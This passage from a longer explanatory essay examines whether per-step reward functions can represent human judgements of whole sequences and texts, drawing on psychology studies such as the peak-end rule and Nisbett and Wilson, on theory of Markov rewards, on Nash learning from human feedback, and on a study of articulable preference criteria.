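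### Other ways of asking

Fifteen years later, Loewenstein and Frederick showed how much these preferences depend on the question asked. They asked 340 people about the French and Greek dinners again. Half of them said which order they preferred, and 51% chose to have the French dinner last. The other half said which order they would pay more for, and only 37% chose the one with the French dinner last.

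In another experiment, 131 students chose between two orders for doing three unpleasant tasks on consecutive days: getting an electric shock with a blood test, putting a hand in ice water, and counting words. Of these students, 73% chose to start with the shock, so that the days improved. When 150 other students said how much payment they would demand for each order, 65% named the same amount for both.

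Frederick and Loewenstein also let people build their own sequences by spreading a fixed number of massages, films, sushi dinners or headaches over several years. About half of the schedules were roughly even, and the rest were as likely to decline as to improve. Frederick and Loewenstein suggest that choosing between ready-made sequences draws attention to the most obvious difference, that one improves and the other declines, while setting a price or a schedule makes people think about other things, such as fairness between years or the downside of waiting.

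These results are evidence against a general preference for improvement, and they fit separability better than the earlier results do. A plain sum predicts equal prices. An even schedule also fits a sum if each extra massage in the same year is worth a little less. People may roughly add things up when the task makes them think about totals. But training data for reward models usually consists of choices between two ready-made sequences, the format that brings out the preference for improvement.

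### Plain sums of money

Money might seem the most natural thing to add up, and the preference for improving sequences often disappears when the sequences are payments. *Cumulative Weighing of Time in Intertemporal Tradeoffs* (Scholten, Read and Sanborn, 2016) reviews two studies with real payments in which 80% and 62% of participants preferred falling payments to rising ones. But in a study of wages that Frederick and Loewenstein cite, 83% of people preferred a salary that rose from $23,000 to $27,000 over five years to one that fell by the same steps, perhaps because people expect wages to rise.

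Discounted sums still run into trouble with money. Scholten and colleagues offered people either $1,000 in two years or $500 in one year and another $500 in three. At any constant interest rate r other than zero, the two smaller payments are worth more today, because

$$\frac{500}{1+r} + \frac{500}{(1+r)^3} > \frac{1000}{(1+r)^2}$$

reduces to r² > 0. Yet 71% of 429 Americans and 79% of 321 Britons chose the single payment. Colleagues and students who made the same choice explained that they would have the full amount sooner.

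A separable formula could explain this result if $1,000 were worth more than twice as much to people as $500, but it can't explain another finding that the paper reviews. People choosing between $100 today and $150 in a year become more patient if the first option reads "$100 today and $0 in one year", although a payment of zero adds nothing to a sum. Scholten and colleagues propose that people weigh the total against the time it takes to accumulate. This model isn't a simple weighted sum either, and in their experiments it predicted choices about money better than discounting or Loewenstein and Prelec's improvement model did.

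### Choosing more pain

In all of these studies, people looked ahead to events, most of them imaginary. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) asked about events people had just experienced. Thirty-two male students held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14 °C, for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they held the other hand in water at the same temperature for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water slowly warmed to about 15 °C, which is still unpleasant. The order of the trials varied between students. The students, who expected a third trial, then had to choose which of the first two to repeat.

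The longer trial included all the pain of the shorter one and added more, but 22 of the 32 students chose it. During the trials, the students had recorded their discomfort on a dial from 0 to 14. Discomfort was about 8.4 after 60 seconds in both trials and fell by an average of 2.65 during the extra 30 seconds. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least 2 points, 17 chose the longer trial. Of the other 11, who noticed little or no relief, 5 chose it. In a repeat of the experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 chose the longer trial.

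These choices violate what Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) call temporal monotonicity, the principle that adding moments of misery should make an experience worse. Any sum with positive weights satisfies it. On average, the students judged correctly which trial had lasted longer, but they didn't use that knowledge when they chose.

Kahneman and colleagues explain the result with the peak-end rule: people judge a past episode by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its last one. Duration then has little influence, which researchers call duration neglect. In an earlier study by Varey and Kahneman, participants read a series of discomfort ratings that had supposedly come from another person, one every five minutes. They judged the series 2-5-8-4 to be much less unpleasant than 2-5-8. Here is how four rules score the two series, where a higher number means a worse experience:

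| Rule | 2-5-8 | 2-5-8-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 15 | 19 |
| Average of peak and end | 8 | 6 |
| Average of all ratings | 5 | 4.75 |
| Sum plus the final change | 18 | 15 |

The longer series is worse only under the plain sum. The last rule comes from *When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?* (Ariely and Loewenstein, 2000), which uses it to show that the cold-water choices don't prove duration neglect. A person could care about every extra minute and still prefer the longer episode because it ends with an improvement.

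They also argue that leaving duration out of a rating can be sensible. Someone who asks how your trip to the Grand Canyon was wants to know what the place is like, and may use the answer to decide how long to stay. A rating that rose with every day you spent there would mislead them. In experiments with annoying sounds, Ariely and Loewenstein found that people paid much more attention to duration when they chose between a sound and a fixed alternative than when they rated sounds one at a time.

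### Peaks, ends or averages?

The table also shows that an ordinary average can account for the same judgments as the peak-end rule, and later research has not clearly distinguished the two. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 effect sizes. Peak and end together correlated at 0.58 with people's later evaluations, about as strongly as the overall average did, while duration had almost no effect. *Mental effort and discomfort*, a study of a demanding mental task, found that the average, the peak and the end each helped to predict how much effort people remembered, but the total did not.

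The peak-end rule does worse on stories. In *From Experience to Memory* (Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues, 2019), 40 students watched a narrative virtual-reality film of about 14 minutes. Their average emotional ratings over the whole film predicted their overall judgement better than the peak and the end did. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that the peak-end rule has the greatest advantage over averaging when an episode is intense and falls into distinct segments.

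Whether people average or add matters only when sequences differ in length. For two clips of ten steps each, the average and the sum always give the same ranking, so evidence that people average doesn't count against a reward model that adds up steps within clips of equal length. For chatbot answers, which vary in length, the two can give different rankings. Adding a mildly useful sentence to an excellent answer raises the sum but lowers the average. *End Effects of Rated Life Quality* reports a similar pattern in judgements of whole lives, where people rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly above the same life with some mildly pleasant years added.

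### From experiences to texts and agents

Several of the proposed causes don't apply to a rater who compares two chatbot answers. People may postpone a French dinner because they enjoy looking forward to it, or get a visit to the aunt over with because they dread it, but a rater neither looks forward to nor dreads the last paragraph of an answer. Memory should also matter less, because a rater can reread the beginning. The 2021 paper on tree-structured rewards similarly let raters rewatch clips of agents. It showed the clips side by side, on a loop and with no time limit, in the hope of partly reducing the peak-end effect.

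Some of the effects, however, appear even when people judge from a description. The participants who compared 2-5-8 with 2-5-8-4 felt no discomfort, and those in the study of life quality judged other people's lives. The evidence closest to text is in *Retrospective evaluations of sequences*, where Poirier, Kusev and colleagues (2015) found that the position of a single negative item changed how pleasant people rated a list of words to be. They attribute such shifts to whichever moments come to mind most easily. But a word list has no argument or plot, so the result is weak evidence of how people judge an essay, where a sentence can change the meaning of everything before it.

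Some direct evidence suggests that people don't judge an agent's behaviour by simply adding up its rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes two clips that each lose one point per step and total −2, yet expects readers to prefer one of them. It found that a model based on regret, or how far the agent's decisions fall short of the best available ones, predicted people's real choices better than sums did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids using sums to simulate human judgements for the same reason. The cause differs from that in the cold-water study, because here the rater is judging how well the agent chose.

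A reward with access to a record of earlier steps can do more than fixed weights can, so the question of what a reward can express in principle remains open. It is also unsettled whether a reward should copy these judgements. Kahneman and colleagues call choosing the longer trial a mistake, and doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would keep a hand in the water.

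## Can a single number per step express a judgement of the whole?

The students who chose the longer cold-water trial did not add up their discomfort moment by moment, but a reward function might still match their choice. Designers can choose the reward for each step, so they might find numbers whose total matches a judgement of the whole. Computer scientists have worked out when such numbers exist.

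### The case for the reward hypothesis

Taha, in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, dates the hypothesis to 2004, when Richard Sutton proposed that maximising the expected sum of one reward signal can stand for every goal and purpose. A simple argument supports him. If designers know which action an agent should take in each state, they can give a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for any other, so that only the behaviour they want earns the maximum. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, confirm that a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action, can make any single policy optimal if it always takes the same action in the same state.

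A more general argument starts from preferences over histories, which are complete records of what an agent observed and did. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who laid the foundations of modern decision theory, proposed four conditions for rational preferences:

- Completeness: given any two options, the judge prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a judge who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
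- Independence: mixing both options with the same chance of some third outcome doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

If a judge's preferences meet all four, there is a utility function u whose expected value ranks every option as the judge does. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, point out that a reward then follows at once. At each step, the agent receives the change in utility:

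$$r = u(\text{history after the step}) - u(\text{history before the step})$$

Suppose a critic's running score for a three-line poem starts at 0 and goes to 2, then 1, then 5. If the reward for each line is the change in score, the rewards are 2, −1 and 4, which add up to the critic's final score of 5. This works whatever the critic cares about, including how the last line relates to the first. But the reward for a step can then depend on everything that came before it, which a Markov reward does not allow.

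### A task that no Markov reward captures

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks survive this restriction. They considered three ways to define a task:

- a set of acceptable policies, all of which should score higher than every other policy;
- an ordering of policies, for example into great, good and bad;
- an ordering of trajectories, such as "reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or at least get to the halfway point in under twenty".

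For each kind, they proved that some tasks have no Markov reward. Their smallest interesting example has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each state. A musical version is a two-bar melody in which one bar should be loud and the other soft, in either order. The state is the bar number. Let a and b be the rewards for playing the first bar loud and soft, and c and d the rewards for playing the second bar loud and soft.

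| First bar | Second bar | Total reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loud | Soft | a + d | Yes |
| Soft | Loud | b + c | Yes |
| Loud | Loud | a + c | No |
| Soft | Soft | b + d | No |

The rewards for the two acceptable melodies add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the rewards for the two unacceptable ones. So no choice of the four numbers can make both acceptable melodies score higher than both unacceptable ones. Discounting the second bar doesn't help, because it multiplies c and d by the same factor. For a similar reason, per-step rewards can't express "always move in the same direction" for a robot whose state is its position on a grid.

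Abel and colleagues also wrote efficient algorithms that either find a suitable reward or report that none exists. They ran one on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Inexpressible tasks are clearly not rare, but because the sets were random, we can't infer how often designers want such a task.

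### The condition that a judge of order or endings breaks

Bowling and colleagues identified exactly what a Markov reward needs in addition to the four conditions. Let t be a first step, and let A and B be two ways to continue. Their fifth condition amounts to

$$u(t, A) - u(t, B) = \gamma(t)\,[\,u(A) - u(B)\,]$$

where γ(t) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on the first step. A first step can shrink the difference between two continuations, but it can't reverse it, and how well each continuation fits the first step can't matter. Preferences that meet all five conditions have a Markov reward, and preferences that break any of them don't.

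A listener who wants contrast breaks the fifth condition, because a loud first bar makes a soft second bar better and a soft first bar makes it worse. The cold-water students broke it too. On its own, 30 seconds in cold water is presumably worse than none, but after 60 seconds in slightly colder water, most of the students chose the extra 30 seconds.

A preference for improvement is less of a problem. Someone who always gives later steps more weight needs a γ(t) above 1, and Bowling and colleagues show that this is allowed under a slightly weaker condition, which requires only that adding the same first step to two continuations never changes which is better. Putting the French dinner after the Greek one can satisfy this condition, but moving the French dinner because a lobster dinner follows can't, since the lobster dinner still cancels out of the comparison whatever the discount factors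 are.

Bowling and colleagues answer the objection that people are irrational by distinguishing a person's goal from their behaviour in pursuing it. That answer may apply to the cold-water choice, which Kahneman and colleagues themselves considered a mistake. It doesn't apply to the melody, because wanting a soft bar after a loud one isn't irrational.

### Several aims, risk and open options

Skalse and Abate argue that a reward should rank imperfect policies correctly as well as make the best policy optimal, because training rarely finds the best one. They found that most tasks in three broad groups fail this stricter test.

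The first group combines several aims. A Markov reward can express a combination only if it ranks policies as a weighted sum of the aims would. It generally can't express "safety first, then speed" or "make the worst-served aim do as well as possible". For example, suppose an agent can give a point to one of two people at each step and should help whoever has less. The right choice then depends on who received the earlier points.

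Risk causes a similar problem. A cautious person may prefer a guaranteed 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists would model this preference by applying a curve to the total, such as a square root, which gives 2.24 for the safe option and an average of 1.66 for the gamble. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can apply such a curve across all conceivable trajectories, at least for discount factors of 0.5 or more. It can only rescale the total or add a constant to it.

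Skalse and Abate also describe "modal tasks", which concern what an agent could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start". In a known building, a designer can list the rooms with no way back and penalise entering them, but the list will be wrong in a different building. Judging an agent by regret, as people seem to do with clips of behaviour, is similar because it depends on which better decisions were available.

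In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) found a further difficulty when aims lose value with delay at different rates. In his example, a day of play is worth 0.5 and loses half its value for each day of delay, while a day of work is worth 0.3 and loses a tenth.

| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
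| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is one day of play followed by work. But the agent faces the same choice the next day, so it makes the same calculation, plays again, and ends up with the worst plan in the table. Pitis proved that, under mild conditions, no Markov reward can combine such aims and also keep the agent to its plan.

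He fixes this by multiplying each aim's weight by its own discount factor as each day passes. After a day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3, or 2.70, and playing for another day and then working is worth 2.68, so the agent starts to work. The reward now depends on how many days have passed, so the agent has to keep track of them.

### Putting the history into the state

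Pitis's remedy follows the standard approach of adding whatever matters about the past to the state. For the two-bar melody, the state only needs to include how the first bar sounded. A reward of 1 for a contrasting second bar then expresses the task perfectly. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) uses a more general version, in which a small automaton, a machine with a limited number of memory settings, tracks events, and its current setting is included in the state the agent sees.

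A designer who doesn't know which facts matter can store the entire history, but the number of possible states then becomes enormous. The melody network from *Sequence Tutor* had 38 options at each step, so there are about six quadrillion possible histories of ten steps. Most of them would never occur twice, so the agent couldn't learn about each one separately. Storing the history also doesn't solve modal tasks, because a record of what happened doesn't show what else was possible.

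A language model needs nothing extra for this repair. Its state is already the prompt and everything written so far, and the network has learned to handle texts it has never seen before. Any scoring U of complete texts can be turned into per-token rewards by giving a reward of 0 for every token except the last and U(text) for the last. Without discounting, the total reward is then exactly U(text), and the reward is Markov because the final state contains the whole text.

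Skalse and Abate allow for this case in their proof about risk. They note that if an environment branches like a tree, so that only one path leads to each end point, a Markov reward can reproduce any transformation of the total. They consider the exception unimportant because a designer would have to know the environment in detail. That objection is fair for a robot, but designers do know the environment for text, since writing a token adds it to the end.

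So requiring a reward to depend only on the current state doesn't prevent it from expressing a judgement of the whole text. For the ferry company, U could have included what the passenger needed to know. But this only works if such a U exists, and the argument gives no way to find it.

### When preferences go in a circle

No scoring of texts can fit someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Bowling and colleagues see no loss here, because they think no coherent goal can contain such a cycle. But a group can have cyclic preferences even if every member is consistent. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with three people and three responses, which could be three poems:

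| Reader | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | C | A | B |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Third | A | B | C |

Two in three readers might prefer poem A to poem B, two in three B to C, and two in three C to A. If all the pairs are equally common in the training data, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives the three poems equal scores, so it predicts an even split in every comparison and misses the clear majority in each.

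Researchers have long debated whether individuals have cyclic preferences. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) describes cycles as routine in pooled judgements, whether the judges are people or language models. This matters because developers usually train one reward model on judgements from many people.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Because it doesn't score each response separately, it can represent a cycle in which most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

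With cyclic preferences there may be no best response, so they define a best policy, which can mix responses. If P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that people prefer a response from policy π to one from policy π′, the goal is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

This is the policy that does best against its toughest opponent. It is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In the poem example, a policy that always writes A loses two-thirds of its comparisons against a policy that always writes C. A policy that writes each poem a third of the time wins half of its comparisons against any opponent, as in rock-paper-scissors.

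In training, the language model plays this game by writing one response to each prompt while an opponent writes another. The reward is the preference model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the language model's response, minus a KL penalty for drifting from the starting model. The opponent is a blend of the current model and the starting one. Munos and colleagues prove that this method converges to the equilibrium of the game with the penalty included, in a simplified setting where the policy is a table of probabilities.

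Munos and colleagues tested their approach on summaries, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. The judge preferred summaries from their best version to those from a model trained with an ordinary reward model 59.8% of the time. The figure was 48.9% for a version trained only against itself and 14.8% for one trained only against the fixed starting model. They say the experiment was not meant to show that their approach is superior, partly because the preference model and the reward model may have differed in quality. The experiment also didn't test whether cycles made any difference.

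### Later work on cycles

Much of the later research has tried to stabilize or extend the method. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found a possible instability in plain self-play and proposed a more stable version. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applied Nash learning to models that generate images.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, combine an ordinary score with a correction for cycles. Their model predicts preferences between responses i and j from

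$$s(i, j) = r_i - r_j + c(i, j)$$

where r is a score for each response and c is a term that can favour A over B, B over C and C over A. Keeping the score has an advantage. An earlier model that used only the cyclic term couldn't always represent a response that beats every member of a cycle, but here a high enough r does it. On RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, the combination improved on Bradley-Terry and on the purely cyclic model, for example by 1.23% with a small Gemma model. The gain is modest, so cycles probably account for little of what that test measures.

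Improvements in chatbots are weaker evidence that cycles matter. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) independently rebuilt Direct Nash Optimization, a practical relative of Nash learning, and ran it on two models in 2024. Length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.8% to 18.4% for an older Mistral model. But GPT-4o also supplied example answers, rated the training responses and judged the results, and a judge tends to favour models trained on its output. Each result comes from a single run.

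More importantly for cycles, the practical version departs from the theory. GPT-4o rates each response, and the model learns from pairs whose ratings are far enough apart. Ratings can't form a cycle, so the ability to represent cyclic preferences did not produce these gains.

### Responses that people cannot rank

Bowling and colleagues distinguish being indifferent between two options from having no preference at all, and cite the difficulty of ranking justice against mercy. Suppose a family can't choose between a funny eulogy and a solemn one. If the two had equal scores, correcting a spelling mistake in the funny one would be enough to make the family prefer it. The family may still be unable to choose, and then no pair of scores describes their view. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to leave out goals that involve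 options that can't be compared.

Nash learning doesn't solve this problem. A preference model always returns a probability, and if raters have to choose, their hesitation looks the same as indifference or disagreement. Recording "I can't compare these" as a separate answer would preserve the difference, but developers would still need a way to decide what the model should write.

### Variety

Some qualities, such as variety, belong to a set of responses rather than to any one response. Suppose a person asks for a joke every morning, and the two best jokes score 5 and 4. Telling the better joke every day averages 5, while alternating averages 4.5. Any mixture scores the weighted average of its responses' scores, so it cannot score higher than the best single response. A KL penalty preserves some variety, but only because the starting model was varied.

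Munos and colleagues present variety as an advantage of Nash learning. In one of their examples, three groups of nearly equal size favour different responses. A policy that maximises a reward always gives the same response, and a tiny change in the group sizes switches it to another. The Nash policy uses all three responses about equally often and changes only slightly when the group sizes do.

But this variety comes from the cycle in the pooled preferences. If 51% of people prefer one joke to each of the others, always telling that joke is a Nash equilibrium, so someone who asks every morning hears the same joke each time. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) similarly regards cycles and diversity as good reasons to treat alignment as a game, but notes that the game's objective also has limitations.

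Designers can get around the problem by scoring the whole sequence as a single text. If the model writes a week's worth of jokes in one go, a reward at the end can penalise repeats, but someone then has to judge all seven jokes to produce that one number.

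## Can people put into words what they judge by?

A score for a whole text can match any consistent judgement of it, but a designer still has to find out what that score should be. Asking people what they judge by may not be enough, because, as the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote, "we can know more than we can tell". People can ride a bicycle, or tell two similar faces apart, without being able to explain how. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge.

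*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports that people sometimes give confident but wrong explanations of their own choices.

### Stockings, detergent and a novel

In one study, Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewer asked about it directly. In a version with four different nightgowns, 378 people also favoured the item on the right.

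In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and then did tasks such as naming a detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled the share of answers they hinted at, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Students explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. When the researchers suggested that the word pairs had played a part, about a third agreed, but these reports were unreliable. For some answers nobody reported any influence, and for others far more people reported one than the pairs had probably affected.

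In the study closest to judging a text, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown in the bath. Some read it without a description of the baby's filthy crib, some without a description of the baby, and some without either. Neither cut detectably changed the emotional impact that readers reported, which differed by less than 0.1 on a 7-point scale. Yet 86% of those who had read about the crib said that the description increased the impact. A reward based on their comments would have given points for a detail that had no detectable effect.

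Nisbett and Wilson think that people in these studies explained their judgements by working out what would plausibly influence them, not by looking back at how they had reached them. This would explain why students who hadn't seen the crib passage expected it to have the same effect that the others reported. It also means that people's explanations will often be right, because the plausible cause is often the true one. For example, a reader who says they gave a text a low rating because of its spelling mistakes is probably right.

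These studies can't show how often people are wrong in general, because the researchers chose situations where they expected mistakes. The researchers also acknowledge that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

Newell and Shanks raise a more basic objection in *Unconscious influences on decision making*. Suppose shoppers look at the stockings from left to right and switch to the next pair whenever it seems no worse than the last. If the pairs are identical, they will always end up choosing the one on the far right. They would then be correct to say that they chose on quality, since position affected their choice only by setting the order in which they looked. Newell and Shanks also cite later experiments in which people predicted their own responses better than observers did, so people seem to have some insight that observers lack.

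The objection is a good one, but it doesn't help much with writing a reward. A criterion such as "good quality" gives four identical pairs the same score, so it can't reproduce the shoppers' choice, whichever explanation is correct. To do that, a reward would need to reflect how the shoppers compared the pairs, which none of them volunteered.

### When giving reasons changes the judgement

Asking people for reasons can also change the judgement that the reasons are supposed to explain. *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) compared 49 students' ratings of five strawberry jams with the ratings of trained experts. After tasting the jams but before rating them, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, and the other half listed their reasons for choosing their university major. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious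 Decision Making*, the students' ratings had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings if they wrote about their majors, and 0.11 if they wrote about the jams.

In a second experiment, 243 students chose among college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than a control group's did. Wilson and Schooler suggest that giving reasons draws attention to criteria that aren't the best, while evaluating many attributes makes the options seem more alike. Evaluating every attribute is close to what a judge does with a rubric, although a rubric usually specifies how much each attribute counts.

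The MIT Press Reader points out some weaknesses in the jam study. Most students tasted all five jams before giving their reasons, so they may have mixed up or forgotten the flavours. In an early version, people gave their reasons straight after tasting each jam and agreed more with the experts, but only five people took part. Students may also lack the experts' vocabulary for describing jam accurately.

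The students' ratings closely matched their written reasons, so the reasons seem to have accurately described the new ratings, which differed from the ones the students would otherwise have given. Whether the change is bad depends on how much weight the experts' opinion deserves. In a follow-up, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede that attitudes formed after reflection might be better informed, but suspect that the change can do harm.

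Developers who train reward models mostly avoid this problem by recording only which text a person chose. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) observes that, as a result, the reason for a choice usually remains unknown, perhaps even to the person who made it. But researchers can still search for criteria that predict the choices, without asking anyone to explain them.

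### Three ways to predict a choice

Spangher and colleagues did this with their 2.8 million texts, which come from seven fields: mathematics, coding, law, academia, journalism, creative writing and humour. Some of their records of people's judgements were decisions by gatekeepers, such as whether a conference accepted a paper. Others were selections by editors and juries, or the votes, citations and followers that a text attracted. The researchers turned these records into 42 tasks, in which a predictor has to work out from a text whether people favoured it. They compared three predictors:

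- programs, which can check, for example, whether a change to some code makes any tests fail;
- programs together with written criteria, such as whether a story's rhythm holds when read aloud, which a language model applies to each text;
- a language model trained on the texts themselves and on people's choices, which can also use the scores from the programs and criteria.

The researchers combined the scores in the first two cases by training the same small language model that they used for the third. If the third predictor does better than the second, the text contains some clue to people's choices that the programs and criteria leave out. Spangher and colleagues call this difference the articulability gap. The verifiability gap is their name for the improvement from adding written criteria to the programs, since it represents what people can describe but a program can't check.

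### Finding the criteria

A poor list of criteria would make any judgement look hard to put into words, so the researchers used four automatic methods to search for good criteria. One method shows a language model examples of texts that people did and didn't favour, and asks it to propose criteria that separate them. Another finds patterns in a neural network that correlate with people's choices, then asks a language model what the texts with those patterns have in common. The researchers also drew on 53,413 criteria from sources such as online rubrics, professional guidance and community rules.

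They turned each criterion into both a program and an instruction for a language model. They then had a language model revise both to measure the criterion more consistently, until further changes stopped helping. The model making the revisions had no information about which texts people had favoured, so it couldn't turn a criterion for rhythm into a prediction of popularity.

No search finds everything. To estimate what was missing, Spangher and colleagues borrowed a method called capture-recapture, which ecologists use to estimate how many animals or species they haven't seen. If nearly all the criteria in the latest round of searching are ones that earlier rounds had already found, there are probably few left to find. Their main estimate is

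$$\text{value of undiscovered criteria} \le G \cdot \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

where G is the improvement in prediction from the last round and μ is the share of that round's proposals that were new. Suppose the last round improved a predictor's score by 0.004 and a fifth of its proposals were new (these numbers are invented). The undiscovered criteria would then add at most 0.004 × 0.2/0.8, or 0.001. This is the total that further rounds would add if each improved the score by a fifth as much as the one before.

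The estimate assumes that searches find the most useful criteria first, so a rare but very valuable criterion could make it wrong. The researchers tested the estimate by cutting their searches short at 30 points and checking how much the later rounds had added. The gain stayed within the estimate every time.

### Removing misleading cues

The trained model, by contrast, can use clues that have nothing to do with quality. For example, a story posted at a busy time of day may get more votes, and its text may contain traces of the posting time. Such clues would make the gap look larger than it is.

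Spangher and colleagues looked for features that carry information from outside the text, and for features that predict success only because they are correlated with something else. For instance, horror prompts might attract both more first-person stories and more votes, which would make first-person writing look popular in itself. A language model then judged whether each feature reflected the quality of a text or just its circumstances. To check these tests, the researchers planted false clues in the data, such as a footnote mark on 55% of the successful jokes and 15% of the others, and the tests caught all of the clues.

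They removed some misleading clues, such as signatures and automatic notices, from the texts. They dealt with others by comparing only similar texts, such as stories of about the same length, or by subtracting the part of each predictor's score that these clues could explain. These corrections slightly change what the scores measure. After a correction for length, a predictor no longer scores higher for favoring longer stories, even if readers do prefer them.

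### Story upvotes, worked through

One of the tasks uses r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to a prompt and readers vote on them. The researchers measure prediction by AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the predictor gives a random story that counts as popular a higher score than a random one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1.

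With eight criteria, the AUC was 0.607. With 144 it was 0.665, and the researchers estimate that it would level off at 0.668 however long they searched. The trained model reached 0.792. Because guessing already gives 0.5, the share of the predictable preference that the criteria capture is

$$\frac{0.665 - 0.5}{0.792 - 0.5} = \frac{0.165}{0.292} \approx 57\%$$

The paper's printed formula has the trained model's AUC in both the numerator and the denominator, which would make the share 100% in every task. This appears to be a misprint, since the version above gives the 57% that Spangher and colleagues report.

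The trained model's AUC of 0.792 is partly due to misleading cues. It fell towards about 0.73 as the researchers removed up to 70 of these cues.

| Trained model | Criteria | Gap | Share that the criteria capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.792, before removing cues | 0.665 | 0.127 | 57% |
| 0.73, after removing cues | 0.665 | 0.065 | 72% |

So about half of the gap in this task may come from things like timing and topic, rather than from anything readers value in the writing. The second row assumes that the correction doesn't change the criteria's AUC. Spangher and colleagues seem to put the part that only the trained model captures at 34 to 43%, more than the 28% in the second row. The 34% figure would fit if the correction also lowered the criteria's AUC to about 0.65.

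They also tried to close the gap by using different statistical methods to combine the criteria and by building separate sets of criteria for different kinds of story, but neither made a difference. Adding the part of the trained model's score that the criteria couldn't reproduce raised the AUC from 0.665 to 0.773 and closed 85% of the original gap. The trained model therefore seems to have picked up information that the criteria lack, not just a better way to weigh them.

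A stronger language model might apply the criteria more accurately. The researchers estimate that an ideal judge would raise the criteria's AUC by at most 0.031 in any task. That is small compared with a gap of 0.127, but if the largest gain were in stories, it would close nearly half of the 0.065 gap there.

### Which judgements are hardest to state?

In creative writing and peer review tasks, the criteria missed 34 to 39% of the preference that the trained model could predict, compared with 8 to 26% in mathematics and 8 to 28% in coding. Even in mathematics and coding, people judge more than correctness. On a mathematics question site, programs that checked correctness had an AUC of at most 0.55 for predicting which answer the asker would accept. Written criteria, such as whether the argument is brief and every step follows, reached about 0.65.

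Spangher and colleagues expected humour to be one of the hardest fields to put into words, but on Reddit's joke forum the written criteria captured about 85% of the predictable preference. Programs did badly at checking jokes, capturing on average only about a third of what programs and criteria could predict together.

One of the two strongest criteria for jokes was misdirection followed by a reveal, which a comedy teacher could explain. The other was whether a joke seems likely to go viral, which is a more doubtful example of putting a judgement into words. Asking a language model whether people will want to share a joke is close to asking whether they will like it, and the model's answer depends on what it has absorbed about jokes and audiences, which the criterion doesn't state. Spangher and colleagues similarly say that what counts as articulable depends on the judge.

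The kind of decision mattered as well as the field. Selections by editors and juries were the easiest to predict from written criteria, and votes by large groups were the hardest. For academic papers, the criteria captured 64% of what the trained model could predict about prizes, 61% about acceptance and 58% about citations. The contrast was much sharper in creative writing, where the criteria predicted expert "best of" lists as well as the trained model did. Across 28 tasks, the gap between the criteria and the trained model tended to be larger when more people took part in each decision, with a correlation of 0.46.

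Spangher and colleagues relate this pattern to the sociologist Harry Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge. Collins argues that groups share norms that change too often to be written down, and that people learn these norms by taking part. The pattern could also have a simpler explanation. A jury reads everything on its list, while votes and citations also depend on who saw a text and when. If the corrections for misleading cues missed some of these influences, crowds would seem to have more unstated taste than juries even if they didn't.

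### What the criteria miss

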